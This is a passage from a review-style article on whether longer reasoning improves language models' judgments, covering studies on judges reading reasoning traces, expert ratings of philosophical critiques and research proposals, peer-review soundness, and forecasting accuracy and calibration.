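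Ni and colleagues read 40 cases in which a DeepSeek reasoning model and its ordinary counterpart disagreed. In 85% of them, the reasoning model assumed that everyone would apply the labelling guidelines the same way, while the ordinary model took account of people's different backgrounds. This is some of the best support so far for the transfer hypothesis, which holds that habits learned on questions with answer keys don't suit other questions. The finding also helps reconcile the two studies. Chen and colleagues compared the same models before and after reasoning and found a modest benefit, whereas Ni and colleagues compared models with different training. The harm may therefore come more from what the training rewarded than from the reasoning itself.

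### Reading another model's reasoning

A judge's own reasoning is different from a long argument written by someone else. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, asked judges whether an answer was correct, showing them either the answer alone or the answer with the reasoning that had produced it. The judges had to respond without any reasoning of their own.

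On one set of factual questions, only 23% of the answers were right. Qwen3-8B accepted 58% of them when it saw the answers alone and 88% when it also saw the reasoning, so its accuracy as a judge fell from 58% to 33%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead accepted fewer answers when it saw the reasoning, 19% compared with 43%, and its accuracy rose from 76% to 84%, although it also rejected more correct answers. The stronger judge could apparently use the reasoning to find mistakes. But when the answers came from a more capable model, DeepSeek-V3.1, every judge accepted more of them after seeing the reasoning.

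On easy mathematics, weak judges scored much higher when they read the reasoning. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 75% to 95% because it began to accept nearly every answer, and 94% of the answers were correct.

Part of the effect came from how smoothly the reasoning read. Tu and colleagues inserted true but irrelevant statements into it, such as how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. Putting four of these at the start lowered GPT-4o's acceptance rate from 49% to 18%, although the answers and the rest of the reasoning were the same. Putting them at the end lowered it only to 39%.

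These results don't show that deliberation misleads a judge. Another model's trace is a case for an answer that model has already chosen, and Tu and colleagues did not let their judges reason through the question themselves. When Jayarao and colleagues let judges do so, the judges became less easily swayed by length.

The difference is only partial, however, because a model that has just written a long trace also reads it before giving its verdict. Tu and colleagues had models judge their own answers immediately after producing them. Qwen3-8B accepted 61.4% of its own answers, almost the same as when it acted as an outside judge and read the reasoning (61.7%), and more than when it saw only the answers (53.7%). Qwen3-14B showed the same pattern, but Qwen3-32B did not. Having just written the reasoning did not make the smaller models less likely to be persuaded by it.

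## Expert agreement: judging arguments and research proposals

Two research teams have collected experts' opinions to use in place of correct answers, one on critiques of philosophical arguments and the other on research proposals. Both tested whether longer reasoning brings models' judgments closer to the experts'.

### How experts score a critique

The dataset from Cooper and colleagues holds 951 critiques of 442 short texts on subjects such as ethics, decision theory, politics and AI safety. Models wrote about half of the critiques. To find critiques that are hard to judge, the team had its best judge models rate a large batch, then picked some on which the judges disagreed and some that they rated highly, rightly or wrongly. The dataset therefore contains more critiques likely to mislead a model than an ordinary sample would.

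Experts give each critique seven scores from 0 to 1. *Centrality* measures how much the text depends on the claims the critique attacks, and *strength* measures how far the critique refutes them. The product of these two scores is the share of a reader's confidence in the text that the critique should remove, so a critique that scores 0.5 on both should remove a quarter of it. Four other scores cover correctness, clarity, padding and whether the critique sticks to a single issue. For the overall score, experts start from the product, then raise it for insight or lower it for errors and confusion.

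One text praises approval voting, in which people can vote for as many candidates as they like, partly because they don't have to vote strategically. A critic replies with the case of Alice, who likes A slightly more than B and hates C. If Alice is confident that C will lose, she does best to vote only for A, so she still has to think strategically. Four raters differed widely on the strength of this reply (0.55 to 0.94), but their overall scores all fell between 0.27 and 0.35. The reply is a fair point against one of several claims in the text.

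Cooper and colleagues score a model by comparing its overall ratings of two critiques of the same text with Emery Cooper's ratings. The penalty is zero if the model ranks the two in the same order as she does, the gap between her ratings if it reverses them, and half the gap if it rates them equally. Reversing critiques she rated 0.95 and 0.05 therefore gives a penalty of 0.9, while reversing a 0.45 and a 0.43 gives only 0.02. The *ranking error* is the average penalty, taken first over the pairs for each text and then over the texts. There are 856 pairs in all.

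Random ratings have a ranking error of 0.173, which implies an average gap of about 0.35 between the two critiques in a pair. A model with an error of 0.09 therefore misranks pairs that account for about a quarter of the total gap. The best model tested, GPT-5, had an error of 0.080.

### A mistake about the hidden "ought"

In the argument about Aunt Dahlia, one critic objected that the first premise already contains an "ought". The experts rated this objection at or near 0, but Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9, one of the model's largest mistakes on the dataset. Its written analysis shows how the mistake happened.

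Opus 4 noted that the premise describes somebody's belief and is grammatically descriptive, which is why the objection fails. But it then claimed that the belief's content "smuggles in" an "ought", called this a well-known fallacy and praised the objection as devastating. That kind of fallacy is real, and the objection resembles the standard way of exposing it. The models that mistook a trivial question for the birthday paradox made a similar error.

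Cooper and colleagues call this a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches a wrong conclusion without much thought. They found that measures such as showing models worked examples could lead them to reason much more thoroughly, which avoided only some of these failures. This suggests more reasoning of the right kind can help. But worked examples also show a model what the raters value, so the improvement may not come from the extra reasoning alone.

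### Thinking on and off

Cooper and colleagues then compared ten pairs of models with and without "thinking", the developers' name for deliberation. The table gives ranking errors, so a negative change is an improvement:

| Model | Without thinking | With thinking | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 | 0.086 | −0.004 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.099 | 0.094 | −0.005 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.098 | 0.112 | +0.014 |
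| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.112 | 0.118 | +0.006 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.146 | 0.135 | −0.011 |
| Qwen3-30B (two versions) | 0.139 | 0.138 | −0.001 |
| Qwen3-4B (two versions) | 0.142 | 0.149 | +0.007 |
| Mistral Medium and Magistral Medium | 0.145 | 0.141 | −0.004 |
| Mistral Small and Magistral Small | 0.165 | 0.150 | −0.015 |

Six pairs improved, three got worse and one stayed the same. Each error has a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.02, which is wider than any of the changes. Those intervals somewhat overstate the uncertainty, because both members of a pair rated the same critiques, but the average improvement is only about 0.001, so there is little sign of a hidden benefit. The last four rows compare separately trained models. In the first six, where only a setting changed, the gains and losses cancel out.

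OpenAI's o3-pro is a version of o3 that uses more computation on each answer. Its ranking error was lower than o3's (0.083 against 0.094), but the difference was again within the intervals. The two were almost equal on a second measure, which compares most of the seven scores with the expert's.

Cooper and colleagues had believed that longer reasoning could raise scores. Their best guess about why it didn't is that developers train reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, and that this training doesn't carry over to conceptual questions. This is the transfer hypothesis. The results match its prediction but don't test it directly, because none of the comparisons holds the amount of reasoning fixed while changing what the model was trained on.

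Another possible explanation is that, even with thinking off, the models seem to have written out an analysis before rating a critique, as Opus 4 did when it went through the rubric score by score. If so, the comparison was between a few hundred words of reasoning and a longer stretch, and it would miss any benefit from the first few hundred words. The Claude models also had a thinking budget of 10,000 tokens, but they may have used less than that.

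### Experts who checked their own ratings

The experts' ratings show that the models had room to improve. In one exercise, four to six experts independently rated up to 52 critiques, then met for seven to eight hours to discuss them. One of the experts, Emery Cooper, went back over most of her ratings before the meetings and before seeing anyone else's. Her average distance from the group's eventual ratings, on the measure that covers most of the seven scores, fell from 0.123 to 0.077, compared with 0.169 for GPT-5.

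So rechecking her ratings brought an expert closer to the group's considered view, on the same kind of question where thinking helped models little. She could consult the best models' ratings as she rechecked, but felt that they helped much less than the checking itself. The comparison slightly overstates her agreement with the group, because her own final ratings count towards its average.

The meetings narrowed nearly all the large disagreements to 0.3 or less. Raters could agree on how strong a critique was even when they held opposite views about its conclusion, which supports the idea that arguments are easier to judge than the questions they are about.

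Three large disagreements remained. One was about a text claiming that poverty doesn't make people less free, because only interference by others can. A critic's reply compares someone born without legs with someone whose legs the government removed at birth, and finds it odd to say that only the first is free to walk. Cooper rated this reply 0.35, and three colleagues rated it between 0.70 and 0.78. They differed over how compelling the example is, and it's hard to see how further reasoning would have settled this.

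### Newer models on a larger set of arguments

The dataset has since grown to 1,461 critiques and become part of a wider test, which Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) describe in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*. A model's score is now 100 times the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average, according to the research group Epoch AI. Because the experts' ratings are noisy, even an ideal judge would probably score only about 85. The best models still score well below that, although scores have risen steadily since late 2024.

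These results can't show how much of the rise comes from reasoning, because Cooper and colleagues ran every model at its maximum effort. The index also includes 407 multiple-choice questions about decision theory, such as how to act when someone can predict your choice, and these have correct answers. Claude Fable 5 got 98% of them right. Models can thus answer nearly all difficult conceptual questions that have an answer key, but they still disagree noticeably with experts about the quality of arguments.

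### Choosing between research proposals

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested a choice much like the funder's. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 short proposals for AI safety research, three for each of 45 questions. One question was how to anticipate attacks that a monitoring system's designers never thought to test. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 (typical model output) to 5 (worthy of an experienced full-time researcher).

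Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. They had 90 minutes to score fifteen proposals and an hour to discuss them, or about ten minutes per proposal.

A pair of proposals could enter the test only if a researcher was strongly confident about both after the discussion and had scored them at least two points apart. That researcher's preference became the label. After Baig and colleagues limited each proposal to ten appearances, 92 pairs remained. A single researcher labeled 38 of them, so a model that shared this person's tastes would have a considerable advantage.

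Baig and colleagues estimated how well a person would do from the scores of researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the labeller. These scores matched the labeller's preference 77% of the time. That estimate may be a little low because, for many pairs, different people scored the two proposals, and one of them may have been a harsher marker. On the 50 pairs where a single other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

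### One model that gained from effort

Claude Fable 5 agreed with 48% of the labels at low effort, no better than guessing, and with 60% at maximum effort. Its agreement also rose, from 46% to 58%, when it scored each proposal separately instead of comparing two. This is the clearest sign so far that longer reasoning can improve a verdict on an open question.

No other model improved in both formats. The main comparison covers five models, but Baig and colleagues also tested a larger group. Of the eleven models tested in the separate-scoring format, only Fable 5 clearly improved. When eleven models take a noisy test at several effort settings, one may well show a large gain by luck.

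With 92 pairs, each percentage has a margin of error of about ten points. Fable 5 matched the labels on eleven more pairs, and how surprising that is depends on how many of its verdicts changed. If 21 changed, 16 for the better and 5 for the worse, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 3% of the time. If 41 changed, 26 for the better and 15 for the worse, it would do so about 12% of the time. The second format makes luck in the model's sampling a less likely explanation, but it uses the same pairs and labels, so the gain could still be a lucky match with this particular set.

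One check suggests the effect is real. Four proposals appear in ten pairs each, so one opinion about any of them can move the score by several points. Baig and colleagues removed every pair containing any of these four, which left 52. On those pairs, Fable 5 still improved with more effort and reached 62%.

The wording of the task matters too. In the main test, the prompt tells the model to predict how one particular researcher scored the proposals. When Baig and colleagues asked for the models' own judgment instead, extra effort generally helped less. Fable 5 again reached 60% at maximum effort. The new wording raised Opus 5 from 51% to 62%, almost as large as the change in Fable 5's score across the whole range of effort settings. A developer who wants to train a model on its own deliberated verdicts needs to ask for the model's own judgment, the version of the task where extra effort generally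 helped less.

Fable 5 also had the researchers' scoring guide in its prompt. Without the guide, it agreed with only 46% of the labels, fewer than at low effort with the guide. Reasoning seems to have helped it apply the guide's standards, much as small judge models needed a written policy to decide which requests were unsafe.

The test covers only modest amounts of reasoning. At every effort setting, models had to write about a hundred words of reasons before giving a probability, so even low-effort verdicts came after some reasoning. At maximum effort, Fable 5's responses averaged at most a few thousand tokens, and it couldn't search the web for earlier work. Claude Opus 5.5 reasoned for far longer in the heated-plate experiments, where it improved.

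### What more effort did not correct

The scoring guide required researchers to ignore how well each proposal answered its question. The models were given the same guide but didn't follow it. When two proposals answered the same question, 42% of the models' written justifications were based on how well the proposals matched the question, compared with 5% when the proposals answered different questions.

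At maximum effort, Fable 5 agreed with 69% of the labels on pairs with different questions and 31% on pairs with the same question. Hiding the question raised agreement on the same-question pairs to 47%. Across five models, hiding it raised agreement on these pairs by an average of 17 points. There are only 18 same-question pairs, but the pattern appears in most of the models.

Longer reasoning may not correct this bias. As in the jam study, it could give extra weight to whatever is easiest to put into words, and it is much easier to say whether a proposal answers the question asked than whether it would teach anyone something important.

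Baig and colleagues also asked models which proposal in each pair was more important, more practical or more novel. The models' overall choices correlated strongly with their own ratings of importance (0.56 to 0.83), but those ratings correlated only weakly with the researchers' labels (0.23 at most). The models' ratings of novelty matched the labels better (0.36 to 0.51) but had little relation to the models' overall choices.

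So the models could detect novelty, which the researchers rewarded, but gave it almost no weight. More reasoning about the proposals wouldn't necessarily fix that, because how much novelty should count depends partly on the funder's priorities.

### How much the researchers agreed

The researchers' first opinions were a poor guide to one another's. For pairs of proposals that answered the same question, the table shows how often other researchers shared a preference, according to how confident the first researcher was:

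| Confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Baig and colleagues report that discussion combined with filtering for confidence raised agreement from 53% to 68%. But the table shows that after discussion, agreement fell slightly overall and rose only among strongly confident researchers. The 68% is based on only about 60 comparisons, so it could easily be off by ten points.

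Discussion seems to have done more for those confident researchers than cancel out noise in their scores. Averaging the two partners' scores from before they talked gave 57% agreement, no better than the 59% for one strongly confident researcher alone. This fits the evidence that small groups gain by exchanging reasons as well as by pooling estimates.

Baig and colleagues had a model identify the main cause of each of 129 disagreements in recordings of the researchers' discussions. In 17%, one person had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one person didn't know of relevant earlier work. Rereading or a literature search could fix these. But 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new cases, and 21% from giving different weight to importance, practicality and novelty. Careful thought may narrow such differences, but it won't reliably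 remove them.

The labels in the final test are thus a selected minority of the researchers' opinions. Requiring a gap of two points raised agreement further, to around 80%. Baig and colleagues judged these filters partly by how much agreement they produced in the same data, so the 77% estimate may be too high. The estimate also ranges from 70% to 82% depending on which pairs are randomly dropped to keep any one proposal from appearing too often.

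The researchers had also discussed the proposals with a colleague before labeling them, which the models could not do. The 77% therefore describes people after discussion, and it is weak evidence of how a researcher working alone would compare with Fable 5.

### From agreement to accuracy

Agreement between experts puts a rough limit on how accurate they can be. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that each researcher picks it with probability p, independently of the others. Two researchers then agree with probability

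p² + (1 − p)².

An agreement rate of 53% corresponds to p of about 0.62, and 77% corresponds to about 0.87. On these assumptions, 13% of the labels in the final test are wrong, so a perfect judge would score 87%. A model that agreed with 60% of the labels would pick the better proposal about 64% of the time.

The calculation holds only if the researchers' mistakes are independent, and they probably share some. Baig and colleagues recruited all ten through one fellowship programme and one research centre. If people in that community overrate a fashionable method, the researchers will agree on the wrong judgment, and a model that judges the method more accurately will score worse for disagreeing with them.

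Baig and colleagues' figures allow a small check on what Fable 5 based its verdicts on. Fable 5 agreed with 64% of the labels on the 63 pairs where most of the other researchers' scores supported the label. On the 16 pairs where most of the other scores went against the label, it agreed with nine labels (56%), though a judge that followed the majority's opinion should have rejected most of them. Sixteen pairs are too few to tell whether Fable 5 was applying a shared understanding of quality or guessing one researcher's taste well.

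### Labels from peer review

Peer review provides many more expert opinions. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) extracted 1,099 research plans from papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, and removed the results. They asked twelve models whether each plan could properly test its hypothesis. They labeled the plans using the reviewers' soundness scores, which did not cover novelty or likely impact.

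With a standard prompt, the models approved an average of 74% of the plans that reviewers had scored as unsound. A stricter prompt cut this to 20%, but it also cut the share of sound plans they approved from 92% to 36%. GPT-5.4 went from approving about three-quarters of the sound plans to rejecting every plan in the set. The stricter prompt mostly made the models more likely to reject plans, without making them much better at telling sound plans from unsound ones.

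Ho and colleagues varied the prompt but not the reasoning effort. Comparing their reasoning models with the others wouldn't isolate the effect of longer reasoning, because the models differ in many other ways and the paper wrongly lists GPT-4o as a reasoning model. All twelve models had to write a detailed justification before their verdict, so brief reasoning didn't prevent the bias towards approval. Whether longer reasoning would help is still unknown, but it's worth testing, because GPT-5.4 caught more bad legal citations at high effort without flagging more good ones.

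GPT-5.4 could recognize blatant flaws. When Ho and colleagues altered 100 sound plans so that the experiments plainly didn't fit the hypotheses, its approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. It had more trouble detecting subtler flaws, which is where longer reasoning could improve its verdicts.

The labels in this study also depended on which experts judged the plans. The conference reviewers had read the full papers, including the results, so Ho and colleagues asked twelve machine-learning researchers to judge 327 of the plans from the plans alone. The published figures imply that these researchers agreed with the reviewers on about 80% of them. They rejected about 50 plans that the reviewers had considered sound, and approved only about 17 that the reviewers had considered unsound. Perhaps good results made some plans look sounder to the reviewers than they were, or the full papers answered doubts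 that the plans alone had raised. The models' bias towards approval was about equally strong when measured against either set of labels.

### When experts' choices and experts' ratings conflict

Researchers also show their judgment in the projects they choose. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave models the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025, had them write more than 90,000 proposals, and measured how closely the ideas matched those in papers that people published in 2026. The proposals matched those papers only 18% as well as the papers matched one another. This tests what models propose rather than how they judge, and Zhong and colleagues didn't vary reasoning effort.

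Eleven reviewers rated 192 documents, half of them proposals by models and half papers from 2026, without knowing which were which.

Llama 4 Scout's proposals matched the most human ideas but received the lowest overall rating, 22.5 out of 100. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's proposals matched far fewer and received 46.9, close to the 49.5 for the human papers. The reviewers often guessed which documents came from a model, which may have influenced their ratings, but that can't easily explain such a large difference between two models.

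The same models can therefore rank in opposite orders depending on whether they are scored on agreement with what researchers go on to do or with how researchers rate a proposal. Longer reasoning that brings a model closer to one of these standards might move it away from the other. Running the projects would check the experts' judgments as well as the models', and some researchers have begun to train models on such results.

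## Resolved forecasts: accuracy and calibration as effort rises

Among questions that researchers can eventually score against the truth, forecasts are the most similar to open questions. To make a forecast, a model has to decide which past cases are comparable and how much each piece of news should count, much as a funder has to weigh the merits of two proposals.

Forecasting questions resemble uncheckable ones only until the event resolves. Developers can then train models on the outcomes, so a model may forecast well because of practice that it could never have had at judging philosophical critiques. Forecasts also depend less on values, and a single news report can nearly settle one. Searching is therefore unusually valuable in forecasting, which makes the value of thinking harder to measure.

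### Three months of news, one day at a time

*FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) replayed the news from late December 2025 to March 2026 to AI agents, one day at a time. The agents could search only articles published by the simulated date, and could revise their forecasts every day. Each agent had 330 questions, such as who would become Nepal's next prime minister, all of which resolved after the models' training data ended.

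The questions came without answer options. The agent had to name up to five possible answers and give each a probability. Its score on a question was

1 − Σ (p − y)²,

where p is the probability it gave an answer, and y is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The sum also includes the right answer if the agent failed to name it. Higher is better, unlike with the Brier score. Certainty in the right answer earns 1, certainty in a wrong one earns −1, and abstaining earns 0.

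The Seattle Seahawks won the 2026 Super Bowl. An agent that had given them a probability of 0.55, and two other teams 0.25 and 0.10, would score 0.725. An agent that had given them only 0.15, and three other teams 0.55, 0.20 and 0.10, would score −0.075. The second agent included the winner in its forecast but would score slightly below the 0 it would get for making no forecast.

This rule penalizes overconfident guesses. If an agent assigns probability p to a single answer that has probability q of being right, its expected score is 2pq − p². As with the Brier score, the best policy is to report q, but here the expected score turns negative when p exceeds 2q. The best agent in the study picked the right answer about a quarter of the time. At that accuracy, an agent that always reported 25% would average about 0.06, one that reported 50% would average 0, and one that claimed certainty would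 average −0.5.

Goel and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at five effort settings, from none to extra-high. With no reasoning, its score was strongly negative, but its accuracy fell much less, so its main problem was assigning too much probability to its guesses. Both measures improved with effort up to the "high" setting, but not beyond it. The score improved most between no reasoning and a little.

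The run with no reasoning was the most overconfident. If reasoning mainly entrenched the model's first beliefs, the runs with the most reasoning should have been the most overconfident instead. The reasoning traces show that models spent much of their reasoning deciding what probability to give, which could explain the result.

Even at its highest effort setting, GPT-5.5 gave the wrong answer a probability of at least 50% in 27% of the questions it got wrong. Goel and colleagues call this significant overconfidence. The figure doesn't prove that, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster is also wrong about half the time when it gives an answer a 50% probability.

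### More thinking or more searching?

At high effort, GPT-5.5 also made many more tool calls, which an agent uses to search the archive, read articles and submit forecasts. The higher settings therefore gave the model more evidence as well as more reasoning, and the comparison doesn't show which of the two improved the forecasts.

The same study has a partial answer. Goel and colleagues kept GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort and changed what it could find:

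| What GPT-5.5 could search | Right answers | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The simulation, with new articles every day | 24.8% | Positive |
| The simulation, with no new articles after the first day | 17.9% | Negative |
| Each question on its own, the day before it resolved, with unlimited searching | 31.2% | About the same as in the full simulation |
| The same, but with the results of one search | About half as many | Strongly negative |

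With only one search, the model still had a strongly negative score at extra-high effort. Much of the benefit of effort in forecasting probably comes from better searching. Nobody can search for the verdict on a new argument in the same way, so effort is likely to help less on open questions than the FutureSim curve suggests.

The second row shows the most worrying result for deliberation. After the agent stopped receiving news, it kept revising its forecasts and growing more confident without any new evidence. This belief entrenchment occurred in the same model whose forecasts improved with effort when it could look things up. One reason may be that agents reread their own notes. Goel and colleagues saw models treat their earlier rationales as established facts and make overconfident mistakes as a result.

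But three models all did worse when they started afresh each day, without notes. When a search turned up only weak or stale evidence, an agent with notes often kept its earlier, sensible probability, while an agent without them reasoned through the question again and moved too far towards a plausible alternative.

Agents also struggled to recover from poor first forecasts. In another experiment, every agent began with the forecasts of the weakest one, Qwen3.6 Plus. The agents had nearly three months of news and could see that their scores were negative, yet none got back to zero, the score for not forecasting. Reasoning within a single answer could similarly fail to correct a poor forecast if the model settles on it before the reasoning begins.

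### A procedure that needs less effort

Prediction markets are exchanges where people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a contract's price works as a probability. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (Cao, Du and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of using GPT-5.4 to forecast questions taken from one of these markets, Polymarket, before they resolved. The standard agent alternates between thinking and searching the web until it is ready to give a probability. The other follows a procedure called AuditForecast.

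The procedure begins with a base probability, which the agent calculates from data if it can. The agent then looks for facts that the calculation leaves out and gives each one a multiplier, above 1 if the fact makes the event more likely and below 1 if it makes the event less likely. It applies the multipliers to the odds, which are the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't.

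One question asked whether Apple's shares would close above $300 on May 19, 2026. The latest price was $296.71. From the usual size of the stock's daily moves, the agent calculated a 23.6% chance, or odds of 0.308. Weak overnight trading in the wider market got a multiplier of 0.85. The stock had recently risen above $300 several times and mostly failed to stay there, which got 0.78. Good company results got 1.12. So the final odds were

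0.308 × 0.85 × 0.78 × 1.12 = 0.229,

which is a probability of about 19%. The shares closed below $300. Three "deep research" agents, which make long searches and write full reports, had said 43%, 45% and 75% after roughly twice as many searches or more. One of them estimated along the way that a rise of the required size had a 30% to 40% chance, listed arguments on both sides, and ended at 45%. This is only one question, and Cao and colleagues chose it to illustrate their method, but it shows how a probability can drift upwards in the course of a discussion.

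Both agents ran at low, medium and high effort on 90 questions that resolved in May 2026. At low effort, the standard agent's forecasts became markedly worse, while the structured agent's changed comparatively little. The structured agent had a clearly better Brier score than the market price at all three settings. At medium and high effort, it made far fewer searches than the standard agent.

Written instructions seem able to replace some of what effort provides. A model at high effort may work out that it should start from a base rate, and a model at low effort does so if told to. However, 90 questions is a small sample for measuring differences in Brier scores, especially when many concern share prices in the same few weeks. The test also has the same confound as FutureSim, since the standard agent's searching changed along with its thinking.

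In the larger test, at medium effort, the procedure helped more on price questions than on sports. It lowered GPT-5.4's Brier score from 0.106 to 0.095 on Polymarket questions about shares, and from 0.160 to 0.126 on those about cryptocurrencies. On sports, the score went from 0.254 to 0.252, both slightly worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. This fits the idea that the benefit comes from working out consequences, because price questions depend on a calculation and match results mostly don't.

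The procedure also requires the agent to merge factors that have the same underlying cause, so that it doesn't count one reason twice. If a piece of news justifies multiplying even odds by 1.5, the probability should rise from 50% to 60%, but counting the news twice raises it to 69%. When Cao and colleagues removed the rule, the agent kept 2.6 factors per question instead of 1.1 on the questions where it would have merged some. Its forecasts moved further from the base probability, and its Brier score worsened from 0.088 to 0.104. Only about 16 questions were involved, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, longer reasoning could plausibly make a model overconfident in this way, since a longer list of reasons is likely to contain more repeats. The same would apply to a list of objections to a research proposal.

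### Thinking without searching

In the main experiment of *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026), models couldn't search, which helps isolate the effect of thinking. The experiment asked for 400 population statistics, such as the percentage of Germans who are extremely conscientious. These aren't forecasts, but they require similar estimation, because the researchers calculated the answers from raw data and the models were unlikely to have seen the exact figures. Each model gave its best estimate and a range it was 95% sure contained the true value.

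Nine reasoning models took part, most of them at low, medium and high effort. The table shows six of them. "Typical error" is the median percentage by which the estimates missed:

| Model | Unanswered (low / medium / high) | Typical error (low / medium / high) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% / 2% / 2% | 24% / 23% / 23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25% / 25% / 25% | 90% / 93% / 91% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17% / 12% / 13% | 71% / 39% / 37% |
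| GPT-5-mini | 34% / 21% / 22% | 77% / 69% / 64% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% / not tested / 0% | 16% / not tested / 21% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 89% / 15% / 0% | 6% / 26% / 24% |

DeepSeek's fourfold rise in error from low to high effort compares different sets of questions. The low setting allowed only 2,000 tokens of reasoning, and on 89% of the questions DeepSeek used them all and returned nothing. Its 6% error at low effort covers only the 45 or so questions it could finish quickly, which were probably the easy ones. At high effort it answered every question. Gemini 3 Pro's apparent decline has the same weakness. A fair comparison would score both settings on only the questions that the model answered at both.

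Hobor and colleagues found no significant trend in accuracy as effort rose across all the reasoning models combined, and concluded that a model's capability matters much more than effort. The gap between Opus and Haiku supports this conclusion, since Haiku remained far less accurate than Opus at every effort level. But the pooled result includes the distorted low-effort scores and obscures differences between models. All three OpenAI models improved with each increase in effort, while Opus, Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash hardly changed. GPT-5-mini improved while answering more questions than it had at low effort, so if the added questions were harder, its true gain is larger than the table shows.

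The models' ranges were far too narrow, containing the true value only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and setting, instead of 95%. Higher effort widened the ranges somewhat, but not enough to make them significantly more reliable. Claude Opus 5.5 did much better with extra effort on the heated plate, but there it had measurements to re-examine, whereas a model estimating how conscientious Germans are has only its memory. A statistical correction did work. The researchers compared some of each model's ranges with the true values, then stretched the rest accordingly, usually to between two and five times their original size. This method requires known answers to similar questions, which are not available for open questions.

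In a small additional test, some of the models could search the web at low effort, and their estimates got worse overall. Claude Sonnet 4.5's median error more than doubled. GPT-5.2's fell by about half, but with only 32 questions the change was not statistically significant. Searching, like longer reasoning, can lead a model away from a good first estimate. The exact figures were not published anywhere, so a search may often have turned up a plausible statistic that measured something slightly different.

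### Telling a model how to reason

Researchers can also vary deliberation through the prompt. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, gave four non-reasoning models from 2024 a hundred questions that resolved at the end of that year. A control prompt asked only for a probability, which makes the answer close to a first verdict. Thirty-seven other prompts added an instruction, such as to reason step by step, consider how often similar events happen, or be wary of overconfidence.

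Most of the instructions made little difference. Asking for step-by-step reasoning and asking for base rates first each lowered the Brier score by 0.011, but neither improvement was statistically significant in the main analysis, which adjusted for the number of prompts tested. Two instructions clearly made forecasts worse. Asking for Bayesian reasoning, which means starting from a prior probability and updating it with each piece of evidence, raised the score by 0.030, and a prompt called "propose, evaluate, select" raised it by 0.033.

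The Bayesian prompt also produced the boldest forecasts, which were 20 percentage points away from 50% on average, compared with 13 under the control prompt. This doesn't by itself show that reasoning made the models overconfident, because bolder forecasts are a problem only when the model has too little information to justify them. Step-by-step reasoning and "propose, evaluate, select" both produced forecasts about 17 points from 50%, but the first helped slightly while the second hurt.

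Bayesian reasoning hurt accuracy here, although AuditForecast is also Bayesian. In a second study, Schoenegger and colleagues tried a prompt written by expert human forecasters that also works with odds. It asks the model to invent two or three related statements and say how the odds would change if each were true. That prompt raised the Brier score by 0.023. The difference may be that AuditForecast makes the agent find evidence for every factor and leaves the arithmetic to a program, while these prompts gave the models nothing to update on except their own suppositions. The models given these prompts were also much weaker, so the comparison is only suggestive.

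The second study added OpenAI's o1 and o1-mini, which were trained to reason at length. Over all the prompts, they scored 0.216 and 0.217, while GPT-4o, an ordinary model from the same company, scored 0.208. Forecasts made from memory showed no improvement from o1's reasoning training.

### Does reasoning cause overconfidence?

The strongest apparent evidence against extended reasoning comes from a comparison of different models. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nel (2025) put 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi to five models. To measure calibration error, Nel sorted each model's forecasts into ten bands, from near 0% to near 100%, and averaged the gap between the stated probability and how often the event happened. GPT-5.2 at extra-high effort had the largest error, 0.395, and Claude Opus 4.5 had the smallest, 0.120. Nel concludes that extended reasoning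 worsens calibration, perhaps because a model that argues for longer collects more support for its first hypothesis.

The experiment doesn't show how GPT-5.2 would have scored with less reasoning, because it tested the model at only one setting. Comparing GPT-5.2 with Opus 4.5 can't isolate the effect of reasoning either, because the models come from different companies and any difference in their training could affect how they state probabilities.

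The score also may not measure what it should. The prompt asked for a yes-or-no answer and then for the probability that the answer was "yes". GPT-5.2 answered "no" to 231 of the 300 questions, but only one of its probabilities was below 50%, so at least 230 of its "no" answers came with a probability of at least 50% for "yes". It was probably reporting its confidence in its own answer. If so, a "no" with 95% confidence was scored as a 95% forecast of "yes". Opus 4.5 answered "no" 191 times and gave 177 probabilities below 50%, which fits the instructions.

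On that reading, GPT-5.2 was 80% confident on average and right 65% of the time. It was still overconfident by about 15 points, compared with about 5 for Opus 4.5 (74% confident and right 69% of the time), but most of the well-known gap would come from a misread instruction.

Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, made a better-controlled comparison, using 1,367 events from the same market. Every model received the same news sources, which a separate search agent had collected, and the same market prices. No model could gain by searching more. The first four models in the table reason before answering, and Llama 4 Scout doesn't:

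| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 0.184 | 0.042 |
| Grok 4 | 0.189 | 0.043 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | 0.041 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 | 0.067 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 | 0.060 |
| Market price | 0.187 | 0.069 |

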